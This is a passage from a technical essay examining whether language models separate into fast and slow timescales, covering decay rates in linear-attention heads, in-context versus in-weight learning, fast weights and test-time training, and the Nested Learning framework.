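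The weights and the letters were the same with and without reasoning, so the uneven kernel does not show that the early letters were lost. Even after reasoning, the final answer's attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones. In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models had written out a recount of the letters, and the answer drew partly on those counts. The models used at most 12 billion weights per token, so larger models may count better without reasoning.

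Another common way to estimate a relaxation time is autocorrelation, which measures how similar the activations are to those a given number of tokens earlier. It works well only if the similarity depends on that number alone. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that in two pretrained language models it also depends on the position in the text. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily through the text. A relaxation time measured near the start of a document may therefore not apply later.

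Lubana and colleagues also split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder. The predictable part changes slowly and the remainder changes quickly. But their method always produces exactly two parts, so it cannot show that the network has two timescales.

The changing statistics also affect condition 2, because the activations may not settle even to a steady average within one document, despite the frozen weights. This may matter little for pretraining, because each update averages over many positions in many texts.

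### Decay rates in current recurrent and hybrid models

Linear attention makes decay rates measurable again. It replaces the growing cache with a table S of fixed size, which in one common version follows

S(t) = α(t) S(t−1) + k(t) v(t)ᵀ,

where k and v are the new token's key and value. The factor α works like an LSTM's forget gate. A layer usually has several such tables, one for each of its heads, and hybrid models combine these layers with ordinary attention. Some versions also overwrite old content whose key resembles the new one, so information can disappear sooner than α alone suggests.

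This forgetting shows in the predictions. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared a transformer with four linear-attention models on rare tokens that appeared for the second time after the same preceding token. The linear models' loss was 0.13 to 0.24 higher than the transformer's when the first mention was fewer than 512 tokens back, and 0.52 to 0.85 higher when it was further back. Extra training on recall narrowed this difference without any change to the design, so part of it came from training.

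*GateSight* (2026) reports the largest set of measured decay rates, covering 2,304 heads of the hybrid model Qwen3.8-27B. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) divides each head's memory into eight slices with separate decay rates. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports the rates that a much smaller model learned, and *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) examines a network with 15 heads.

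| Source | Parts measured | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *GateSight* | 2,304 heads | A handful to thousands, with a median of 24 |
| *Triadic Linear Attention* | 8 slices per head, ranked by speed | 0.2 for the typical fastest slice, 1,080 for the slowest |
| *SymbolicLight V1* | 12 heads in each of six layers, over four training runs | 7.1 to 11.7 |
| *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* | 15 heads | About 1 to 220 (converted from relaxation times) |

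Whether fast and slow timescales separate by layer depends on the model. In Qwen3.8-27B, every layer has some heads that forget within a few tokens and others that hold information for hundreds or thousands. In the *GatedFWA* (2025) model, the lower layers have a broad range of gate values, while most gates in the higher layers are close to 1 and forget very little.

Some of the spread may come from choices engineers make before training. *DAMI* (2026) starts the heads at different timescales so that together they can approximate the power-law statistics of language. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) adds forget gates to ordinary attention. In the versions whose gates ignore the input, it spaces the heads' starting timescales at a constant ratio, from a chosen minimum to a chosen maximum. The same spacing did not help when the gates could respond to the input.

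Gates that respond to the input have no fixed decay rate. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that the average gate setting in Mamba, a recurrent model, changed with how often a pattern in the input repeated. A half-life measured in such a model is therefore an average over particular texts. The order of the heads by half-life can still be very stable. *GateSight* compared random pairs of documents and found rank correlations of at least 0.99 between the heads' half-lives. The weights alone predicted the order with a correlation of 0.94. Two investigators would probably agree on which of two heads is slower, but they could not tell from a stable order alone where to divide the heads into groups.

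On the whole, the measurements from trained language models show a spread of timescales without a clear division into groups. The spread is wide in most models and narrow in *SymbolicLight V1*. The single-layer model is the best candidate for an exception. Its 15 heads have the same design, but training produced a fast pool of six heads, with relaxation times of 1 to 3 tokens, and a slow pool of nine, with relaxation times of 5 to 322 tokens. The gap between the pools, from 3 to 5 tokens, is a factor of about 1.7. That is no wider than the average gap between successive heads in the slow pool, so the division fails condition 1.

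## How far apart are learning in context and learning in the weights?

The activations of a trained network change on timescales with no clear gap between them, but a wide gap seems to separate them all from the weights. A language model can learn a simple task from a few examples in its context window, but it takes thousands of training updates to acquire that ability. This looks like the most obvious timescale gap in a neural network, though engineers created much of it.

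### A ladder of rates

The GPT-2 small run of Liu and colleagues gives a rate for each part of the system.

| What changes | Time in tokens | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations: interval between one set and the next | 1 | The forward pass |
| Cached keys and values: longest time in memory | 1,024 | The context window |
| Weights: interval between updates | 491,520 | The batch size |
| Momentum: relaxation time | 4.7 million | β |
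| Weights: relaxation time under weight decay | 8.2 billion | η and λ |

The program runs all 480 blocks of a batch through the network before changing the weights, so the weights stay fixed while the model reads any one block.

The interval between updates is 480 times the length of a block only because a batch has 480 blocks. Cutting the same 491,520 tokens into four blocks of 122,880 would reduce the factor to 4 without making any weight change faster. The factor would also be different if measured in seconds, because the run used eight graphics processors that worked on separate blocks at the same time.

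The weights may never change after release, in which case the separation ratio is infinite. This gap is designed, because people decide when the training program updates the weights and when it stops.

### How quickly does a model learn from its context?

The design of the training program puts an upper limit on how long in-context learning can take, but doesn't determine how fast it runs within that limit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained small transformers on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. They measured the loss on the next token when the model could see only the previous n tokens. The loss fell towards its floor roughly as

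n^(−γ),

with γ about 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. With γ = 0.325, halving the distance to the floor takes about 8 times as much context, so the first halving comes after 8 tokens and the second only after about 71. As with GPT-2's integration windows, no single time constant fits. Different network designs gave similar exponents, which suggests that the slow decline comes from the text and not from the network.

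Training also determines how much context a model can use. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model can learn to use a correlation between tokens n apart only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√P for P training tokens. In the stories, correlations fall with distance as n^(−0.88), so doubling the usable range takes about 3.4 times as much training data. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens, so it is unclear whether the same laws hold for windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

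These measurements cover any use of earlier text, but *in-context learning* often means only learning a task from worked examples. A time constant can be a fair description of that kind of learning. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a model with 494 million weights six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding 7 to a number. Its average accuracy rose from 42.4% with one example to 77.7% with four and 85.1% with eight, then levelled off at 89.3% with sixteen and 89.6% with thirty-two. If 89.6% is the ceiling, the gap to it shrinks by a factor of *e* over about 2 examples at first and 3 to 4 examples later.

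Performance on other tasks does not level off so quickly. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the error falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for regression in which only a few inputs matter, and 0.43 for decision trees. Halving the error therefore takes about 2, 4 and 5 times as many examples, respectively.

Performance can also get worse as examples are added. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of several models rose and then declined, and the accuracy of two models built for long contexts dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. A relaxation time requires a process that settles, and accuracy that declines after its peak has not settled.

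The most direct way to look for a relaxation time is to disturb the model and watch it recover. Rød, Streit and colleagues (*When Context Sticks*, 2026) did this with small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions. They began the context with misleading linear examples, then gave examples of the quadratic function the model had to predict. The predictions got worse with more linear examples and improved, with diminishing returns, as quadratic ones were added.

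A learner that gave every example equal weight would behave in much the same way. After 10 misleading examples, it would need 10 good ones to cut the misleading share to a half and 30 to cut it to a quarter. After 100, it would need ten times as many. By contrast, a process with a fixed relaxation time recovers at the same rate however long the disturbance lasted. Training order also mattered. Networks trained on one kind of function after another, ending with the one in the test, recovered fastest, and those trained in random order were the least robust.

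### The same examples in the context and in the weights

Skianis and Likas also trained the model on the examples they had put in its context. They used three methods: Adam on all the weights; LoRA, which trains small additional matrices; and a rank-one update, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a single weight matrix. They tested each trained model with no examples in the context. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks.

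| Examples | In context | Adam | LoRA | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 88.6% |

In-context learning and training the weights need about the same number of examples. In-context learning does better than Adam and LoRA with four examples and slightly worse with thirty-two. The gap is in how often the model has to process the examples. In-context learning needs one pass, while Adam ran for up to 80 steps and the other two methods for up to 120. The trained models also benefited from 30 further labelled examples, which Skianis and Likas used to choose the learning rate and the stopping point.

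Other comparisons give very different ratios. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that methods based on fine-tuning often beat in-context learning alone with as few as 10 to 100 examples. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, 3 examples in the context worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, a ratio of almost 1,700. The tasks, models and training methods all differed, so there is no general ratio between the numbers of examples the two kinds of learning need.

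Learning in context is usually described as fast and needing few examples, while learning in the weights is described as slow and needing many. That contrast fits pretraining, which starts from random weights. But fine-tuning starts from a model that can already produce most capitals and antonyms, so a few examples may be enough to specify the task for either kind of learning.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

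Several mathematical results seem to bring the two kinds of learning even closer together. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a context on part of a transformer is equal to a small change in its weights. In each layer, attention passes its output to a feed-forward network, whose first step is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Write A(x) for the attention output when the model reads only the current token x, and A(C, x) for the output when it also has the context C. The change is

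ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W A(C, x), because A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels the denominator. So the feed-forward network receives the same numbers whether the model processes the context with its ordinary weights or only the token with the changed weights. ΔW has rank one and is the smallest change with this effect.

For example, suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then ΔW has a 1 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, and W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). But if another token has the attention output (0, 1), W + ΔW leaves it unchanged even if the context would have changed it, so each token needs its own ΔW.

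This formula applies to a simplified block. Real transformers also add each step's input back to its output, which Dherin and colleagues handle by also changing a vector of constants. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every position in the text, every layer, and blocks with the normalisation that transformers commonly use. They found that each position has its own rank-one update.

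Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered the designs of Gemma, Llama and other current models. They replaced a Gemma model's context with weight changes recomputed at every token, and the model produced the same text as the original did with its context. They note that infinitely many different weight changes would produce the same output, and that the equivalence does not imply that the model carries out a learning algorithm that makes such changes.

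Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of changes, one for each token of context, as gradient descent. In a remark on this result, they explain that the form itself is an algebraic consequence of adding up changes. Any sequence in which W becomes W + G can be written as a gradient step on the loss

L(W) = −trace(GᵀW)/h,

where h is the learning rate, because the gradient of this loss is −G/h. The same trick would turn a random walk into gradient descent. They therefore place the content of the result in what G measures, which is how much each new token changes the attention output.

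They do have evidence that these changes can amount to learning. For a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights, the total change equals one step of gradient descent on a least-squares error. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the implicit changes with fine-tuning on the same examples. The two kinds of change reduced the test loss in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

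The model never computes ΔW, and its stored weights W stay the same throughout. If we treated W + ΔW as a variable, it would change with every token, so it would belong with the activations. Here too, sorting variables by name, as weights or activations, gives the wrong speed.

The equivalence also holds for every prompt and every setting of the weights, even in an untrained network, so it cannot show that a model is learning, let alone how quickly. Dherin and colleagues measured how much the implicit weights changed with each new token. In transformers, the changes shrank smoothly towards zero as the context grew, whereas in a recurrent network they remained unstable. Shrinking changes are a sign of settling, but they do not imply a fixed relaxation time, since a plain average over n tokens has none and also moves by only about 1/n when another token arrives.

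Skianis and Likas tried to make the effect of a context permanent by writing it into the stored weights, using a version of Dherin and colleagues' formula averaged over 16 queries. Average accuracy was 13%, compared with 89% when the examples were in context, and the method failed completely on translation and arithmetic. Dherin and colleagues had more success in a one-layer transformer that performed linear regression, where a single weight change fitted to as many as 100 queries came close to reproducing the context's effect on new queries.

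Skianis and Likas had better results when they asked frontier language models to edit the weights without any gradient steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 numbers, or 0.002% of the model, and its finished edits reached an average accuracy of 88.5%. Claude drew partly on its own knowledge of the tasks. The edits were also brittle, since accuracy fell to 13% when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, while examples in context still gave 89%. But they show that how fast weights can learn depends on the procedure that changes them, and gradient descent is only one such procedure.

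### When learning in the weights replaces learning in context

The two kinds of learning also affect each other during training. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with two predictors and a switch between them. One predictor memorises the answer to each input, and the other copies labels from the context, giving more weight to labels whose inputs resemble the current one. For each input, the switch learns to use whichever predictor has made smaller errors.

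The memorising predictor improves each time an input comes up. After N appearances, its loss is above the best possible value by roughly

((K − 1)/2) × (ln N)/N,

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is about 0.21 after 100 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000. The copying predictor has a limit that more training cannot remove, because some labels in the context are irrelevant. In one of the paper's examples, the limit is about 0.03 when one of eight labels is irrelevant. The memorising predictor should therefore take over at some point, and it should do so first for common inputs.

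Chan and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned five common and five rare classes. To find out which kind of learning a network used, they tested it with context labels that differed from those in training. Networks trained on little data gave the labels from the context. As the amount of data increased, networks gave the labels from training instead, first for the common classes and then for the rare ones, so at intermediate amounts of data a network used both kinds of learning. In-context learning persisted when the inputs were noisier and therefore harder to memorise. Every network received 50,000 updates, so these results compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not stages of a single run.

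In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) followed the change within one training run. Their two-layer transformer was given two labeled handwritten characters and had to label a third. In-context learning appeared early, coexisted with another strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, then faded. The other strategy used associations stored in the weights to choose between the labels in the context.

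With 32 sequences per batch, this period lasted from about update 94,000 to update 625,000. Each use of in-context learning took only a single pass over five tokens, but the ability to do it changed on the slow timescale of the weights.

The two strategies also shared part of the network. The second layer stayed almost the same during the transition, while the first layer stopped linking each label to the character before it. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own and depended on the slow growth of the strategy that later replaced it. In-context learning persisted when the context contained the same image as the question, rather than another drawing of the same character.

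A small test suggests that memorised facts can override the context in a full language model too. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. They then stated in the prompt that the person in question lived somewhere else. The original model always gave the city from the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one. Even when the fine-tuned model still gave the city from the prompt, it assigned the memorised city a higher probability than the original model did.

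In all these cases, slow changes in the weights alter what happens in the context. Learning in context can also affect the weights. In category-learning experiments by Russin and colleagues, success in context left few errors to drive weight changes. In-context learning did better when the examples of each category came in a block, because the network had previously practised on tasks arranged that way. Learning in the weights did better when the categories alternated, because with blocks the updates for the second category erased what the network had learned about the first. This erasure was visible in the task that depended on two features, where most of the learning took place in the weights.

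### Variables with a gap, learners without one

The gap between activations and weights easily meets condition 1, which requires an empty range of relaxation times. In the GPT-2 run, nothing in the context lasts longer than 1,024 tokens, and no weight can begin to settle before the first update at 491,520 tokens. The speeds on either side of this gap are much more closely spaced. However, this result depends on batch size and block length, so it describes the training program more than the network.

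Condition 2 requires the fast part to settle while the slow part is held fixed. Within one context it often does not, since the loss may still be falling when the window ends. But the program resets the fast part at the start of each block, and each weight update depends on the average over 480 blocks. At fixed weights that average is steady, apart from sampling noise, so the fast part meets the weaker form of the condition, mainly because of the resets.

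The training rule also makes condition 3 easy to satisfy formally. The average gradient of a batch, together with the optimizer state, determines the next change in the weights, so no further detail of the activations would improve the prediction. But this summary has 124 million numbers, as many as the slow part itself, whereas one temperature per room was enough for Simon's buildings. A much shorter summary, such as the number of errors, could help to predict how much the weights will change, but not which earlier associations the change will erase.

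For a released model with frozen weights, condition 4 holds as long as nobody updates them. During training, the same variables also stay on the same sides of the gap, because the program changes activations with every token and weights only between batches. But what the fast variables do can still change. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the activations were just as fast after 20 million sequences as before, but the network now used them to retrieve associations stored in the weights instead of learning new labels from the context. Sorting its variables by speed would have produced the same two groups at both times, even though the fast group supported learning from the context only at the earlier one.

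## What happens when weights change while the model reads?

In the GPT-2 run, the weights stay fixed while the model reads a block of text, and the wide timescale gap between activations and weights depends on their staying fixed. Several newer designs let some of the weights change with every token or every few hundred tokens, even after release. Whether these weights fill the gap depends on how long each change lasts as well as how often changes happen.

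### A memory trained one token at a time

Fast weights go back at least to 1987, when Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut used them to recover old memories in a network. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed them as an alternative to recurrent networks. In the basic version, as Behrouz and colleagues describe it, a slow network turns each input into a key k, a value v and a query q. The key and value change a matrix M of fast weights by the rule

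M ← M + v kᵀ,

and the system reads the memory by computing Mq. Linear attention without decay uses the same rule.

The rule is one step of gradient descent on a small memory M. The loss for storing a key k with a value v is −(Mk)·v, which is low when the memory's output for the key, Mk, is large in the direction of v. The gradient of this loss is −v kᵀ, so a step with a learning rate of 1 adds v kᵀ to M. As with the implicit weight changes of Dherin and colleagues, we learn little from this form alone, because any addition to a matrix can be written as a gradient step. The loss is also linear and has no minimum, so repeated steps do not converge. If a key of length 1 arrives twice with the same value, the output grows from v to 2v.

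Squared error does have a minimum. With the loss ½‖Mk − v‖² and a learning rate η, the step becomes

M ← M − η (Mk − v) kᵀ,

which researchers call the delta rule. Each time a key of length 1 appears, the rule removes a fraction η of the remaining error. With η = 0.5, an empty memory answers with half of v after one appearance and three quarters of v after two. This memory has a relaxation time, about 1.4 appearances in the example, but it counts appearances of similar keys and not tokens. If no similar key comes back for 10,000 tokens, the stored pair stays as it was.

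Test-time training layers replace the matrix with a small neural network. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. For each token, the program takes one gradient step to bring the network's output for the key closer to the value, then runs the updated network on the query. Ordinary training sets the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. In many designs it also sets the small network's starting weights so that it can adapt in a few steps.

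*Titans* (2025) builds a language model around a memory of this kind. Attention over a limited window handles recent text, while a deeper memory network stores older text in its weights. A third set of parameters, the same for every input, holds knowledge about the task. The gradient measures surprise, so text that the memory predicts badly changes the memory's weights more. *ATLAS* (2025) computes the surprise over a window of tokens, because an event can be worth remembering without being surprising throughout. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), the original results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices open.

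### Rewriting the feed-forward blocks

These memories are new parts, so a model that uses them usually has to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. Feng and colleagues avoid this by reusing a part that language models already have. Each feed-forward block multiplies its input by two matrices, combines the two results, and multiplies the combination by a final matrix W. Their method freezes the first two matrices and updates W as the model reads.

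The program splits the text into chunks. It processes a chunk with the current W, then updates W once before the next chunk:

W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ.

The rows of Z are the inputs to W for each token in the chunk, and the rows of V̂ are the targets. The update is again a gradient step on a linear loss. In tests with a model of 1.7 billion weights, chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens worked best.

Earlier methods usually took the target from the current token, which trains the memory to reproduce that token. Feng and colleagues use a learned mixture that includes the tokens that follow. For example, suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and "Marie" comes up again many chunks later. If the target for the first "Marie" was "Curie", the update raises the score of "Curie" as the next word, whereas an update with "Marie" itself as the target has almost no effect on that score. Feng and colleagues prove this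 for a simplified case in which different tokens have nearly unrelated representations.

Feng and colleagues then trained two copies of a model with 4 billion weights on about 35 billion more tokens, one with the method and one without. On RULER, a set of tests for finding and combining information in long texts, the copy with the method scored slightly lower at 4,000 tokens (96.1% against 96.6%) and higher at every greater length. Its lead was largest at 64,000 tokens, at 4.4 points, and was only 2.2 points at both 128,000 and 256,000, although they describe the lead as widening with length. The effect was larger in models of the same size trained from scratch on texts of 8,000 tokens, where the method raised the score at 16,000 tokens from 6.6% to 20.0%.

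### Why the gap survives

After several chunks, W is its starting value plus η times the sum of all the products V̂ᵀZ so far. Nothing in this sum fades, so the changes to W have no relaxation time. Their lifetime is the length of the document, because the program resets W to its starting value at the end. Cached keys and values last equally long.

These fast weights therefore have lifetimes like those of activations, although the program stores them where the ordinary weights used to be. During training, the starting value of W still changes only once per batch, like any other weight. W therefore has a slow part, its starting value, and a fast part, the sum that the program rebuilds for each document. Test-time training leaves the timescale gap between these parts open if the program resets W for each document. Without the reset, changes would carry over from one document to the next, as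 in lasting updates to released models, and the gap could close.

*ATLAS* uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because usually no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as in-context learning for the same reason. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the ways a system can improve after release by how long the improvement lasts. Revised answers disappear when the task ends, test-time weight changes last for a session, and changes to the software around the model, such as its stored notes and skills, can accumulate indefinitely.

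### Levels defined by update frequency

Nested Learning, the framework of Behrouz and colleagues, treats all these parts, in both the network and its optimizer, as memories that compress the tokens or gradients they receive. It ranks them by update frequency, with one update on one data point as the unit of time. If components A and B have the same frequency, A still counts as faster when computing B's state at a given moment requires A's state at that moment. Components that neither rule separates share a level.

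In gradient descent with momentum, both the momentum and the weights change at every step, but the new weights depend on the new momentum, so momentum is the faster level. Adam's two running averages also change at every step, but neither depends on the other, so they share a level even if their relaxation times differ.

The tie-breaking rule, read literally, also produces too many levels. GPT-2's 12 attention layers would form 12 levels, because each layer needs the output of the layer below for the same token. But Behrouz and colleagues describe a transformer as having two levels, with attention at infinite frequency and the feed-forward blocks at zero.

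Zero is easy to explain, since nothing changes the feed-forward weights after training. Infinity comes from treating attention as the exact solution of a small regression problem. For a given query, let s₁, s₂ and so on measure how well each earlier key matches. The vector m that minimises

s₁‖v₁ − m‖² + s₂‖v₂ − m‖² + …

is the average of the values weighted by the match scores, and this is exactly what attention computes. A gradient method would approach this average in steps, whereas attention reaches it at once, as if it had taken infinitely many steps. However, this is a different quantity from the number of updates per data point. By that count, the cache of keys and values changes once per token, so its frequency would be one.

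One level can affect another by passing it output, setting its starting weights or generating the data it learns from. For example, a network generates the gradients that its optimizer learns from.

### A chain of memories

Behrouz and colleagues use the framework to fill the range of update frequencies between infinity and zero. Their continuum memory system replaces a transformer's single feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, each with its own chunk size C. A block adds up its gradients over C tokens, then applies the total in one update. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never updates. When new text overwrites something in a frequently updated block, a less frequently updated one may still hold it. Training the blocks' starting weights together may also return lost knowledge to the more frequently updated block.

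In one version of the system, each block resets to a learned starting point whenever the next slower block finishes its stretch of text, so there is a series of resets instead of a single one at the end of the document.

The Hope model combines this chain with a modified Titans memory. Titans uses fixed matrices to produce the keys and values, but Hope uses small memory networks that themselves change as the model reads. These networks also produce the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say in *Introducing Nested Learning* that Hope can have unlimited levels of in-context learning.

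The table compares Hope with Titans and a transformer. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The models in the first two rows have 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.92 | 15.60 | 14.39 |
| Average accuracy on eight language tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
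| Finding one long code in 16,000 tokens | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| Finding the right line among several keys in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

Hope predicts text better than the transformer but is much worse at finding exact details, probably because a fixed-size memory has to compress what attention keeps in full.

Hope differs from the other models in several ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of having several update frequencies. Two other comparisons come closer. When Behrouz and colleagues removed the chain from Hope, perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.04 and accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.3%. Of the seven parts they removed or changed, only one affected perplexity less. They also added the chain to an ordinary transformer with full attention. The modified transformer did better in 11 of 18 comparisons on retrieval tests, worse in 6 and equally well in 1. It did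 clearly better on the simplest task, finding a passkey, but on the others the difference was at most 3.3 points.

The strongest evidence for several levels comes from learning tasks in sequence. In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English. Models that relied on in-context learning alone did well when they learned each language separately, but lost most of that ability when they learned one after the other. Each additional memory level helped, and with three the model almost matched in-context learning's results on the separate languages. In another test, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models and gave them new categories of text to classify over time. The converted models were more accurate than in-context learning and two methods designed for continual learning.

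After fine-tuning, Hope also kept answering questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens, whereas Titans' performance declined quickly beyond 1 million. But Behrouz and colleagues warn that small models, including Hope, can do much worse on this test without fine-tuning.

In their blog post, Behrouz and Mirrokni present Nested Learning as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. The paper, however, concludes that the problem is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to forget some things to learn others.

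### Do different update frequencies make different levels?

Behrouz and colleagues do not list all their chunk sizes. For the block that updates least often, they name two settings, 512 and 2K, which appear to be numbers of tokens. They conclude that updating this block more often makes the model worse. But they also recommend 2K as a more efficient setting that performs almost as well as 512, which implies that the more frequent updates at 512 worked better. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear.

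The model card *HOPE*, by the developer smallhours19, gives the complete update schedule for a small unofficial reproduction. The model has 30.6 million weights and reads raw bytes in chunks of 512. Its feed-forward blocks update every one, two and four chunks. Training sequences are four chunks (2,048 bytes) long, so the slowest block first updates only as a sequence ends.

These blocks form three levels by the definition. But each one updates half as often as the one before, so no empty range is wide compared with the spacing on either side. As with the power-law spectrum of the Hessian, no dividing point is better than the next. If a designer added blocks that update every eight and sixteen chunks, there would be five levels by the definition, still with no wide gap between them. Behrouz and colleagues want a continuum to replace the division into short-term and long-term memory, so their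 levels are not meant to satisfy condition 1, which requires an empty range of relaxation times.

Even the order of the blocks may not reflect their speeds, because a block that updates less often takes larger steps. Suppose each token's gradient pulls a weight back towards its resting value with curvature *a*. An update that adds up C such gradients multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηaC, so the relaxation time is

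−C / ln(1 − ηaC) tokens,

which is close to 1/(ηa) whatever the chunk size, as long as ηaC is small. With ηa = 0.00005, it is about 19,700 tokens for C = 512 and about 19,000 for C = 2,048. The block that updates a quarter as often settles slightly sooner. An engineer can make it slower by giving it a lower learning rate, but the learning rate does not appear in the definition of a level.

This also limits how well the chain can protect old knowledge. With equal learning rates, delay alone protects a slow block's contents only until the block's next update, which in the reproduction is never more than 2,048 bytes away.

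Condition 2 requires the fast block to settle while the slow one stays still. In the reproduction, the fastest block makes only four updates before the slowest one changes. To remove 95% of a displacement in four updates, each update would have to remove more than half of what remained.

Update frequency is still useful as a design rule. Anyone can read it from the program without measuring anything, and it also applies to parts that have no relaxation time, such as a cache of keys and values. Less frequent updates can save computation too, because the program changes only the blocks due for an update and can process all the tokens within a chunk in parallel. The translation results suggest that spreading memory over several update frequencies can help a model learn one task after another.

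### Lower loss without recall

Many experiments on test-time training report perplexity. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, argue that lower perplexity is good evidence that a model has adapted to the text it is reading, but weak evidence that it has learned anything lasting. Neighbouring passages share a topic, names and vocabulary, so an update on one passage can improve predictions for the next without storing any fact that the model can later retrieve. Measuring the loss on an answer is also an easier test than asking the model to generate it, because the model is given the correct earlier tokens at each step instead of having to produce them itself.

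They propose several tests for any claim that a model remembers what it learned after release:

- Recall: the model answers a question about a fact after the source text is gone, including when the question has new wording.
- Retention: it still answers correctly after a delay.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
- Conflict: a corrected fact replaces the old one.

They also recommend comparing the result with a system that stores the same text outside the weights and looks it up. Where possible, researchers should test each update both after a reset and in a continuous stream, to separate the effect of one item from the accumulated effect of earlier ones.

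Song and colleagues tried this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. They invented access codes, updated the model with one LoRA step on a sentence that stated a code, removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the correct answer fell by 0.50 to 0.67 for direct questions and by similar amounts for reworded ones, but none of the models produced a correct code in any of their 48 answers.

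A stronger update did produce recall in the smallest model, which answered 73% of the questions correctly, both immediately and after a delay, and 54% when the wording changed. But locality fell from 97.9% to 9.7%, so storing the codes had damaged almost everything else the researchers checked. In Simon's terms, the new facts interacted strongly with the rest of what the weights stored, so the change persisted without forming a separate part of the system.

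Storing the text outside the weights worked better in the easier tests. A simple search found the right sentence for all 48 questions. When a code changed, a memory that replaced old entries gave only the corrected code in 68 of 72 cases and both codes in the other four. The model with the one-step update didn't give either code in any of the 72 cases. But when the researchers added misleading sentences with similar wording, the search's top result was wrong all 48 times.

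The zero recall may not carry over to Titans or Hope, because they are trained for updates during use and the Qwen3 models were not. Song and colleagues expect that stronger methods may pass. They also accept perplexity as the right measure when the goal is to adapt to a stream of text. Feng and colleagues' method could not pass a test of retention across documents, because the program erases the weight changes between documents. The translation test for Hope comes closer to measuring retention, since a second language comes between learning the first and using it, but it does not measure locality.

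### Training on a single problem

Test-time training can also be slow. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on one scientific problem to find one very good solution to it. They use LoRA to update OpenAI's open-weight model, which has 120 billion weights. At each step, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and an update makes attempts like the best ones more likely. New attempts often start from good earlier solutions. A run has 50 steps and costs about $500.

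Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts and aims for a high average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the highest scores extra weight instead, because they want one record-setting solution more than many decent ones. Their method produced a program for one step of protein-structure prediction that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also slightly improved the best known bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

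The weights stay fixed until all 512 attempts are complete. With an assumed average of 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 generated tokens per attempt, the model processes about 9.7 million tokens between updates, about 20 times as many as between updates in the GPT-2 pretraining run. Each attempt must fit in a context window of 32,768 tokens, so the interval between updates is about 300 times the longest possible attempt. The timescale gap between activations and weights therefore remains wide throughout the run.

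The changes are also temporary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the model only to find a solution, so their algorithm returns the best solution instead of the new weights. Discarding the LoRA matrices leaves the original model unchanged, so changes would not accumulate over repeated runs on different problems.

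## Are fine-tuning and updates after release a separate timescale?

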